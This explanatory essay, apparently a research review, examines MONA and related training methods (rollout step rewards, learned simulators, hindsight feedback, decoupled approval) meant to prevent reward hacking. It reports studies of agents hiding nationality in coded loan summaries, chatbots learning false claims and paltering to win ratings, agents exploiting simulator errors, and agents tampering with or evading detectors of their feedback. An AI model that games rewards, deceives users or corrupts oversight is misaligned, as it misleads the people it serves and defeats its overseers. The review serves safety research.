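The MONA agent, however, had an advantage of about 50% without hacking. It had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries, earning about 0.4 where the frozen model would have earned about 0.2. The ordinary RL agent ended with a similar advantage, and part of its rise could also have come from better decisions. But the researchers report that its later strategy lowered the frozen model's performance, which better decisions alone wouldn't explain. A cleaner test would make the ordinary RL agent decide from the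 MONA agent's summaries. If it relied on a private code, it would probably do badly.

The rollout caused the problem. In the main experiment, the reward for the decision didn't count toward the summary's score. With rollouts it does, so a hack that used to require credit from a later step is now rewarded within a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. The frozen model still offered some protection, because it couldn't learn the private code that made the later version of the hack so effective.

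### Why developers score steps with rollouts

Developers used rollouts to score steps before MONA appeared. A solution to a mathematics problem may contain nine good steps and one mistake, and a reward based only on the final answer penalises all ten. People can mark each step, but this is slow and expensive. With rollouts, a developer needs only the correct final answers to score each step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out an influential version. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer $a^*$. A separate model, the completer, continues the solution from that step $N$ times and reaches the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. The step then gets one of two scores:

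$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*),\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if any }a_j=a^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If three of eight completions are correct, the soft score is 0.375 and the hard score is 1.

The researchers used eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They trained a reward model on the hard scores, then used its predictions as step rewards in RL. This raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems. When a reward model scored only complete solutions, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

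The hard score can give a wrong step full marks. If the completer recovers from the step only 10% of the time, there is still a 57% chance that at least one of eight completions will succeed, which is enough for full marks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes evidence that labels from rollouts are often worse than human ones.

The benefit for RL is also less certain than these results suggest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, finds that step-level models are often better for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, but that rewards for the whole solution can work better in RL, where step-level rewards may lead to severe reward hacking.

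*Math-Shepherd* resembles simulation with the overseer's policy, because the completer is separate from the model being trained. Farquhar and colleagues list it among the methods that approval in MONA should not use. The risk is fairly small for a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, although a solution can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In a task like the loan application, the same method would reward any summary that led the completer to the expected decision.

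### Who should finish the task

The choice of completer also affects how much the agent learns. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call the completer a prover and reward each step for the progress it makes:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}$ is the chance that the prover $\mu$ reaches the correct answer after a given step. The reward for step $h$ is the change in that chance since the previous step. The researchers add this reward to the usual one for the final answer.

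A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any point, so it succeeds about as often after a useless step as after a good one. A model rewarded with a strong prover's chance of success learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover fails from almost every point, so its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones either. If the model in training acts as its own prover, the step rewards lead to the same updates as the final reward alone. This matches the equivalence between ordinary RL and a perfect simulation that uses the agent's policy.

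To find how strong a prover should be, Setlur and colleagues trained a model to produce a hidden sequence of numbers. They set each prover's strength with a single parameter and started the model at 5 on the same scale. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover at 10, the model reached perfect accuracy in 350 rounds of training.

Another way to adjust a prover is to let it make $K$ attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Consider two steps after which a single attempt succeeds 10% and 30% of the time:

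| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

Four attempts make the difference between the steps much clearer, while 32 nearly erase it. Four attempts also worked best in the researchers' search experiments on Google's Gemma models.

Progress rewards made RL about six times as sample-efficient as final rewards alone and improved accuracy by over 7%. A prover doesn't have to be better than the model it helps. In RL, a prover with 2 billion parameters gave the best results even for a model with 9 billion. This suggests that simulating with the overseer's policy could provide useful approval even if the overseer is worse than the agent. An overseer who is far better than the agent might provide less useful approval. Someone who can book a table from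 any page of a restaurant's website will succeed whatever the agent clicks, so only a penalty for wasted clicks would separate good steps from bad ones.

However, the best prover for learning may be a poor one for safety. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that rises when the prover distinguishes sharply between steps and falls when the prover and the model disagree about which steps help. Protection against hacks depends on this disagreement. For example, blocking the camera raises the expected return of an agent that will finish the cheat but lowers the expected return of an honest overseer. A developer who selects provers only for fast learning may therefore choose ones likely to complete the agent's hacks. The method also keeps the final reward, so an agent could learn a multi-step hack with any prover.

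### From mathematics to agents

A model can continue a solution from its fourth line in eight different ways, because nothing outside the text has changed. Agents often can't repeat rollouts from the same point, because their actions have outside effects. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. It derives step scores without repeated rollouts, by comparing an RL-trained model with a reference model.

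*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also avoids extra rollouts by training a reward model alongside the agent, using whole attempts. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions whether separate step rewards are needed, since GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, already contains an implicit version of them.

These methods save computation, but they don't make approval independent of outcomes. If RL has taught a model to write coded summaries, a comparison with an earlier version of the model will give those summaries a high score. Avoiding rollouts helps MONA only if results don't influence the approval in some other way.

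The other solution is to build a simulator that developers can reset. Many researchers now use language models as simulators. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated feedback without building the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and command lines.

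Training in simulation can work very well. The system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) matched standard RL in some resource-intensive environments using only synthetic interactions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a case on the office-work benchmark OfficeBench where training in simulation beat training in the real environment, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more consistent. These projects use ordinary RL inside the simulator, which is roughly equivalent to simulating outcomes with the agent's policy.

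### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can also get things wrong, which is more dangerous than leaving them out. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier language models as simulators and found that they did much worse when an action changed the environment's state than when it didn't. For instance, a model might show a list of reservations correctly but get the list wrong after the agent cancels one.

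A simulator's errors accumulate over a rollout. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, a 50-step rollout has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a 10-step rollout has a 10% chance. Approval for early steps is therefore the least reliable, because they need the longest rollouts. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy: start from a recorded real situation and simulate only a few steps. *WoVR* (2026) similarly starts robot rollouts near critical moments, because long imagined rollouts can end in a success that never happened. Short rollouts limit the errors, but the overseer then has to judge an unfinished task again.

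Random errors would mostly add noise, but an agent in training seeks out the errors that favour it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem exactly. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat P}(\pi)$ its return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_P(\pi)>J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi')>J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

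An agent trained in the simulator may then prefer the policy that is worse in reality. The paper proves that, if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks them all exactly as reality does, or unless either the simulator or reality rates them all the same. The theorem guarantees that some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders by the simulator and reality, but training may not find that pair.

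Errors about what happens after an action do no harm when only the immediate reward counts, because later events then don't affect how policies rank. Short-sighted training is by itself immune to these errors, but they matter again when the approval comes from a simulated future.

Agents do exploit simulator errors in practice. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a robot arm exploited an error that attached a cube to the arm even when the grasp missed. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an agent's mistakes, which can teach the agent to win their approval without completing the task.

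These hacks differ from the one in the loan task, which earned a high reward from the real labels. A robot that relies on the cube attaching itself will fail with a real cube, so a developer can discover the problem by testing. Flawed simulators can therefore still be useful. *HaWMPO* (2026) found that training in a learned simulator raised a robot policy's average success rate by 15 percentage points to 63.7%, but that imaginary successes could bias the training.

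Developers can also repair a simulator once they know where it fails. In the robot-arm experiment, the researchers ran the trained planner and retrained the simulator on its attempts, including the failures. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers still couldn't say when the agent would find new errors to exploit.

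Such repairs have a drawback for MONA. They use the outcomes of the agent's real actions to change the approval for later attempts, much as traders in a prediction market learn from earlier payouts. They also bring the simulator closer to the real environment, so it includes more of the features that a hack might need. For example, a repaired copy of the restaurant's website might include a manager who believes the story about the dying relative.

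## Hindsight feedback and misled overseers

An overseer can avoid a simulator's errors by predicting outcomes instead, but an agent can distort those predictions too. A shop's chatbot might tell a customer that a cheap television has the 8K resolution they need, when the television's specification doesn't mention resolution. The customer looks forward to owning it and gives the chatbot five stars. Training on that rating rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's hopes, whether or not the television meets their needs.

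Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is a general fault in training on immediate ratings. The value of advice depends on what happens when somebody acts on it. Anyone who rates it immediately has to predict that outcome, and the advice itself influences the prediction. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The objection also applies to MONA, because approval that ignores observed outcomes usually depends on somebody's forecast of them.

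### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from the period afterwards, when the customer acts on it. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and let $s$ be the state of the world, including whether the television really is 8K. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The foresight value $\overrightarrow{V}$ and the hindsight value $\overleftarrow{V}$ are then

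$$\overrightarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad \overleftarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight value takes the probability of each state from the customer's beliefs, $b$, while the hindsight value takes it from an AI system's world model, $P^W$, which predicts what the world is like and how it will respond. The conversation affects $EU$ in both values, as it should, because customers buy different things depending on what they hear. But it also affects $b$, so the chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic.

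In one of the researchers' examples, a television with no stated resolution costs $1,010, and the cheapest one known to be 8K costs $1,438. The researchers score a purchase as −1 if it doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

Suppose the world model gives the cheap television a 30% chance of being 8K. A customer who hears an honest answer makes the same estimate and buys the more expensive one, but after hearing a false claim they would be certain that the cheap one will meet their needs.

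| Chatbot's answer | Customer pays | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's 8K" | $1,010 | 1 | −0.40 |
| "I don't know" | $1,438 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Training favours the false claim under foresight feedback but the honest answer under hindsight feedback. The second result doesn't require an accurate world model. With these prices, hindsight feedback favours the honest answer unless the world model's estimated chance of 8K is above about 87%.

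More importantly, the chatbot can't raise that figure through what it says if the world model isn't given the conversation. With a language model, developers can leave the conversation out of the prompt. A bad world model may still favour the wrong television, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for making the customer more optimistic. Developers can therefore run the simulation with the chatbot's own model, as long as they use a frozen copy that training can't change.

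Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead the simulation has to run. If it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference in utility between two courses of action is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for $N=0$, about 3.1 for 10 steps and about 0.05 for 50. This covers only the cost of stopping early, not errors in the simulation. It also assumes that evaluators score outcomes by what they really care about.

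### Training on simulated customers

The researchers tested the idea on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, a customer with a firm requirement chooses one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, each present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot can see the features, so the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, a simulated customer dealt with two chatbots and chose the one that gave better service. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were two much smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

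For hindsight training, the simulated customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing between the chatbots. The researchers call this partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the products they didn't buy. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
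| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot gave it nearly perfect ratings, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback made the chatbot useful, though its score of 0.18 is still modest. Using the weaker simulator lowered utility by only 0.06, which supports the claim that the world model doesn't need to be very accurate.

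Immediate feedback did less damage when the chatbot learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new replies for a reward model to score. In that case utility fell only to −0.51, perhaps because the chatbot had fewer chances to discover what pleased the evaluator.

The effect also spread beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B originally averaged 0.44 on a set of hallucination tests. After training on shopping alone, it averaged 0.50 with hindsight feedback and 0.43 with immediate feedback.

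### A study with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price. The chatbot had generated its answers in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

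| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so an overseer could not tell from them which chatbot was more useful. The ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

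This is good evidence that first impressions can miss a large difference in usefulness. But the shopping task suited hindsight unusually well, because the researchers had told participants exactly what they needed and a product either had it or didn't. A real buyer may discover only months later that they didn't need an 8K television.

The training used no human ratings, so the results also depend on how closely the simulated customer's preferences resembled a person's. In a separate check, its preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is only limited evidence of close agreement, because a simulated customer that matched the majority 85% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in five.

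### How a chatbot misleads without lying

A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate feedback had affected these chatbots, using products whose features the researchers controlled. When a feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

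Training had mostly changed what the model told customers, without making it much more confused about the facts. The researchers estimated its beliefs from multiple-choice questions and found that its claims had drifted away from those beliefs.

True statements also became more misleading after training. Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility. After training, the drop was 0.89, which was larger than the drop associated with claims made without evidence. An overseer who checked every sentence for accuracy would miss this.

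Errors in ratings make a model more flattering only if they favour flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when flattering replies are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. Purely random mistakes by evaluators shouldn't cause this, but a shared preference for good news could.

Real users seem to somewhat favor conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such conversations with Claude. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

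### MONA's reply

In their response to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues treat sycophancy as single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. For future superhuman models, they think it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is a family of techniques for helping people judge work they couldn't judge well alone, for example by having another AI model point out flaws in the work.

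In the television shop, an overseer who could see the chatbot's product list would notice the false claim and predict a disappointed customer without a simulation. The main experiments compared hindsight with ratings from customers who couldn't see that list. They show that customers are poor judges of advice they can't check, but they don't show that hindsight is better than a well-informed forecast.

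The reply is less convincing for harder tasks. Farquhar and colleagues write in an appendix that every scalable oversight method proposed so far works only up to a point, and that this may be inevitable. Beyond that point, single-step hacks would go unchecked. They accept this risk on what they call pragmatic grounds, because such hacks are often easier to catch than multi-step ones.

### Why both results can hold

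The two sides seem to contradict each other. Simulated outcomes made the shopping chatbot more honest, yet in the loan task, approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought the hidden use of nationality back. The number of steps doesn't explain the difference, since the model in training takes only one action in each case. What matters is how a reply raises its own score, and there are two routes:

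$$\text{reply}\to\text{expectations}\to\text{score}$$

$$\text{reply}\to\text{decision}\to\text{outcome}\to\text{score}$$

A false claim about a television works by the first route, earning a good rating while the customer is still hopeful, but a simulated outcome exposes it. Hindsight makes the score depend mainly on the second route, where the chatbot does best by getting the customer a suitable product at a low price. This gives the chatbot an incentive to influence the future, but in a way the designers want.

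The coded loan summary works by the second route, raising the score by changing the frozen model's decision. Simulating that decision doesn't expose the code, because the task's labels count a decision based on nationality as correct. An overseer who predicted from the summary alone would have had no reason to score it higher for its warm tone.

Changing the scores should therefore reverse the results. If the simulated outcome were the shop's profit, hindsight feedback would reward the chatbot for talking people into the most profitable television. And if loan decisions were scored by whether Welsh and English applicants with the same finances got the same answer, a rollout would expose the coded summary. Neither team tried this, but it would be a fairly easy way to test the explanation.

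### When hindsight fails

Hindsight can fail even when the evaluator wants the right thing, because the outcome may not show what went wrong. In an example from Liang and colleagues' own training, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 had them, and the specification of a third, at $584, didn't include this information. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted. The purchase scores 0.81 by the researchers' measure, but the customer couldn't learn from the outcome that they had paid $180 too much.

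The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the customer all the information about the outcome. This brought ratings into line with true utility, but outside an experiment there is rarely anyone who can supply that information.

People may also judge an outcome using the belief that misled them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most expressed continued belief instead of regret. Hindsight ratings would probably have penalised Claude for drafting the messages and rewarded it for endorsing the conspiracy theories. Some of these users may have changed their minds after the conversation ended,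 which the researchers could not have seen.

A chatbot could learn to raise its hindsight ratings by lowering customers' expectations. If it warns that most 8K televisions flicker, a customer whose television merely works may be delighted. The theory behind RLHS rules this out by treating the customer's preferences as fixed, but a satisfaction rating can depend on what the customer expected.

The world model must also predict consequences without seeing what the agent wrote, which is hard outside a shop. In a shop, it can ignore the sales conversation because the purchase largely determines what happens next. But a world model can't predict the consequences of a program or a research plan without reading it, so the agent's output can fool the model just as it could fool a person.

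*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how such predictions can go wrong. It trained one model to propose research and used another to predict the results. With updates from real experiments, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time, which was accurate enough to guide training. Without updates, it began to overestimate the results as training changed the proposals. The updates help, but they also make the approval depend on real outcomes again, as repairs to a simulator do.

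### When foresight fails

Keeping foresight feedback doesn't help when the overseer can't get the facts independently. Suppose an agent spends a week going through a company's accounts and then recommends buying the company. The overseer has read only the agent's summary, so their forecast depends on what the agent chose to include. The agent could mislead them by leaving out a lawsuit, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

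An AI critic could find the lawsuit if it searched the accounts. A critic that read only the summary could only guess that something was missing, and one trained on the same kind of feedback as the agent might also rate good news more highly. Breaking the week's work into small steps would let the overseer see the agent open the file about the lawsuit, but only if the overseer had time to follow hundreds of steps.

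In this case, hindsight could do better. A simulation that started from the full accounts, without the agent's summary, might include the lawsuit and show the purchase going badly. The score would also have to count the resulting loss. If the score were the company's reported profit at the end of the year, an agent could learn to recommend companies whose lawsuits would come to court the following year, too late for the losses to affect the score.

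## Direct observation

An overseer who trusts neither forecasts nor simulators can wait and see what happens. In direct observation, the agent carries on in the real environment until the task ends, and the rewards it earns along the way set the approval for the earlier step:

$$r^A_6(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)$$

The overseer doesn't have to foresee anything, but the agent gets no protection from short-sighted training.

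### Why this is ordinary RL

MONA trains each step on the immediate reward plus the approval. If the immediate reward is the environment's own reward, the total for step $i$ is

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A_6(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)=G_i$$

$G_i$ is the return from step $i$ onwards, and ordinary RL maximises its expected value. Even the individual updates are the same. A basic policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts how likely each action is, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

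$$G_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

MONA splits the attempt into single steps and replaces $G_i$ with $r^I+r^A$. Here the two are equal, so both methods learn the same thing from the same attempt. Farquhar and colleagues call this construction "Recreating RL" and see no benefit in it.

Heath also describes direct observation as a degenerate limit and doesn't run it. There is little need to run it, because any result for ordinary RL also applies to direct observation. In Camera Dropbox, for instance, an agent with directly observed approval should block the camera about as often as one trained with ordinary RL.

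The overseer could instead watch the whole attempt and score each step using their own judgement. Shah defended this idea in the 2020 debate with Ngo. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person watching would have disapproved of the circling regardless of how many points it earned.

Ngo replied that this fails when the attempt fools the person watching. If ten steps together convince the overseer that the final situation is wonderful, the overseer will raise the ratings of all ten, and training will reinforce the whole plan. Ngo called this setup "semi-myopia" and accepted that it would make agents more capable but also lead to more manipulation. In the loan task, an overseer who watched the agent make one correct decision after another would probably approve of the coded summaries that led to them.

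As Shah pointed out, nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action, so somebody has to predict its long-term effects.

### Perfect approval for a flawed reward

Direct observation measures how well the agent did after a step. An all-knowing overseer could say how well anyone could have done. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return of the best possible policy from situation $s$, and let the approval be $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{i+1})]$. MONA then chooses

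$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r^I(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{i+1})\big]\Big)$$

By the Bellman optimality condition, a standard result in RL, a policy is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best achievable return afterwards. An agent that looks only one step ahead can meet this condition if the approval for each action equals the best return achievable afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues offer this result, Theorem C.3 in the MONA paper, as an "existence proof" that short-sighted training can find the best policy for any task, given good enough approval.

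The theorem is about capability, and "best" means best by the observed reward. If that reward is flawed, perfect approval endorses the hack.

In Camera Dropbox, suppose the agent has pushed a box to the edge of the hole, in full view of the camera. One more push finishes the game honestly. It could instead turn back, block the camera with the other box and then push in both, which would take 15 steps. The approval in Theorem C.3 gives these totals for the next step:

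- Pushing the box in earns $1-0.01=0.99$, with nothing to follow because the game ends.
- Turning back earns $-0.01$ now and an approval of $1.86$, for a total of $1.85$.

An overseer with perfect foresight would therefore call the agent away from the hole to go and block the camera.

The grid experiments avoided this because Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from the designers' scoring, which subtracts a point for a second box. With that approval, turning back is worth only 0.97, since the agent would have to undo the move and then push in one box. The overseer called "ideal" in these experiments wants what the designers want, while the one called "ideal" in the theorem wants the observed reward.

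Direct observation also approaches the theorem's version over time. It scores each step by the reward the current agent goes on to earn. If training works, the agent gets better at earning the observed reward, and those scores approach $V^*$. An overseer who waits for results then eventually recommends the same hacks as an overseer who can calculate the results perfectly.

### What the overseer can safely see

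An overseer can look at a proposed action before the agent takes it, at the action's immediate result, or at the final outcome. Of these, only looking at the final outcome turns MONA back into ordinary RL.

Shah advises showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of an action, $s_{i+1}$. This helps when a click doesn't do what it appears to do. Suppose a restaurant's website has a button marked "Reserve" that opens a form for gift vouchers. An overseer who sees only the proposed click will approve of it, and the agent will learn to click there. If the overseer sees the form, they will rate the click lower.

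Basing approval on the observed immediate result of an action doesn't break the incentive proof in Theorem 3.1. The diagram for MONA already contains an arrow from the immediate result to the approval, and the agent still gains nothing now from a reward five steps later. For example, if the agent installs a browser extension that will later display false confirmations, the approval for those confirmations won't count towards the step that installed the extension.

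When the overseer sees the result of an action, the agent can score well by producing a result that looks good. For example, an agent whose program fails might make it print "all tests passed". An overseer who reads the code can see what it does, but one who only glances at the screen may be satisfied. It is therefore safest to show the overseer the action as well as the result. MONA does not prevent this hack, because it takes only one step.

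How much the overseer learns also depends on what counts as an immediate result. Shah suggested that a step could contain perhaps a hundred clicks if single clicks are too small to judge. Booking a table takes fewer clicks than that, so the immediate result of such a step may be the final outcome of the task. The same can happen with email, because a step ends when the environment responds, and the response may be a reply that arrives a week later and decides the outcome. If the agent gets a table by telling the manager about a dying relative, the overseer sees a friendly confirmation and has to go back to the agent's email to find out how it got the table.

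One commenter on MONA proposed letting the overseer undo any step whose result looks bad. This works for a web page but not for an email that has already been sent.

### When an action corrupts its own score

If an overseer waits to see even the immediate result of an action before rating it, the action can interfere with the rating. Suppose an office agent can edit its overseer's feedback form so that every rating arrives ten points too high. The overseer notices the edit, dislikes it and rates it 0, which arrives as 10. Booking a table without editing the form earns 1, so training reinforces editing the form despite the overseer's objection.

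Scoring each action before the agent takes it would solve the problem, because the action could not yet have altered the form used to score it. But the agent would have to wait for a score before every action, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider impractical. They propose an alternative in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then uses the overseer's answer to make $k$ more or less likely, while $a$ is not scored.

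Suppose the office agent is equally likely to edit the form and to book the table. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just edited the form, so the average score for either rises by 5:

| Action | Overseer's score | Average score received, ordinary approval | Average score received, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the form | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Book the table | 1 | 1 | 6 |

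Booking the table now wins by 1 point, the same margin as in the overseer's own scores.

To see that this holds in general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's real score for $k$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the corruption, which depends on the situation $s'$ that the other action, $a$, brought about. The expected policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

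Because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently, the part with the corruption splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

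On average, the corruption cancels out, leaving the update that the agent would have received from uncorrupted scores. A single update may still reward the wrong action, and large corruptions make training noisier.

Uesato and colleagues assume in their proof that the corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about, but they say this is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. For instance, an agent might show the overseer an article praising the editing of feedback forms. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely takes such actions, but they leave the proof to later work. They also assume that the overseer's real scores are accurate.

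An agent's questions can easily become correlated with its actions by accident. Uesato and colleagues also applied their method to Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. While the agent favours tampering, it both tampers and asks about tampering more often. Over many steps, questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though neither draw affects the other. Dividing the size of each update by the probability of the question corrects this. In a two-action test much like the feedback form, the agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

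Uesato and colleagues then generated 1,000 small random tasks, each with ten situations and four actions. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80% of the true return of the policy that supplied the approval. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval succeeded in every task, and ordinary approval succeeded in 35% of them.

### Apples and movable scores

The larger tests took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In REALab, the agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. The overseer sets a score by moving one block, and the agent can change that score by pushing or carrying either block. Moving one block corrupts a single score, while moving the other corrupts every later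 score.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The approval came from a network that had learned the value of each action from true rewards and did not account for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if a score was ever off by more than 10.

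| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with rewards it can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. For most methods, each figure is an average of only two training runs, but tampering rates varied between runs by less than 3%, except under ordinary RL. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is too small to mean much.

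Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when short-sighted training on approval replaced ordinary RL. The ordinary RL agent went to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but they didn't seek the blocks out. The argument for MONA predicts this, since short-sighted training removes the reason to travel towards a chance to tamper but not the reason to take one within reach.

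The tampering penalty relied on a detector that had caught all tampering by a separate test agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent trained against a scanner for malicious code would also learn to evade it.

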